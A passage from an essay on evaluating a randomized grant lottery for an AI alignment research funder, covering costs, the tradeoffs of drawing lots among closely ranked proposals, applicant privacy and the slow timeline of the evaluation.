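Stafford and colleagues guess that their trial might cost £1 million, about as much as two average Alignment Project grants. That excludes the grants in the trial, which the funder would award anyway. Following 101 teams could cost much less. A half-time researcher at £30,000 a year (an invented figure), plus the payments to applicants, would come to about £175,000 over five years, or 0.6% of the £27 million. Outside money may also be available. According to UKRI's *UK Metascience Unit*, the unit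 has £49 million for 2026 to 2030, partly for research grants on how science works.

A lottery also has the drawback of ignoring some of what reviewers know. In Wang's study, choosing rejected papers by their average score led to more citations than choosing them at random. That lottery included the weakest rejected papers, so a draw within a narrow band should lose less. Suppose the better half of a band of 40 is worth 10% more per project than the other half. Drawing 20 at random instead of picking the better 20 would then lose about one grant's worth of value. Reviewers may not be able to identify the better half anyway. Wang cites an Australian study in which 59% of funded grants would sometimes have lost with a different set of reviewers.

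Applicants could still reasonably object if a weak proposal beat a clearly stronger one. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that this can happen when a funder draws lots among all proposals above a quality threshold. Coe also asks why, if a difference of 0.2 marks is too small to matter, a difference of one mark or ten isn't too small as well. The funder can answer this by measuring how much reviewers disagree and drawing lots only among proposals that reviewers can't reliably rank. More reviewers would make that group smaller. The UK Metascience Unit found that a measure of agreement, on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine, but few funders can find nine reviewers for every proposal.

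The alignment field is small, so even a phrase like "an economist who lost" could identify an applicant. UKRI rounded the counts in its NERC analysis to protect privacy, and an alignment evaluator could publish only group averages. The funder could also keep private which winners were chosen by the draw, since Stafford and colleagues list stigma for winners as a possible harm.

The most serious objection to this evaluation is that it would be slow. For a call decided in early 2027, the main outcome would arrive in 2030 and the persistence results in 2032. By then, AI systems may do much of the research that the grants paid people to do. The one-year survey would be more useful for the next decision, because by early 2028 the funder would know how many rejected projects had gone ahead anyway and who had paid for them.

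Funders could get a larger sample by combining the results of draws from 2027 to 2033, but the effect of a grant could change a lot over those years. It would be better for several funders to run draws in the same year, even if they have to agree on a common outcome to measure before any of them opens its call.
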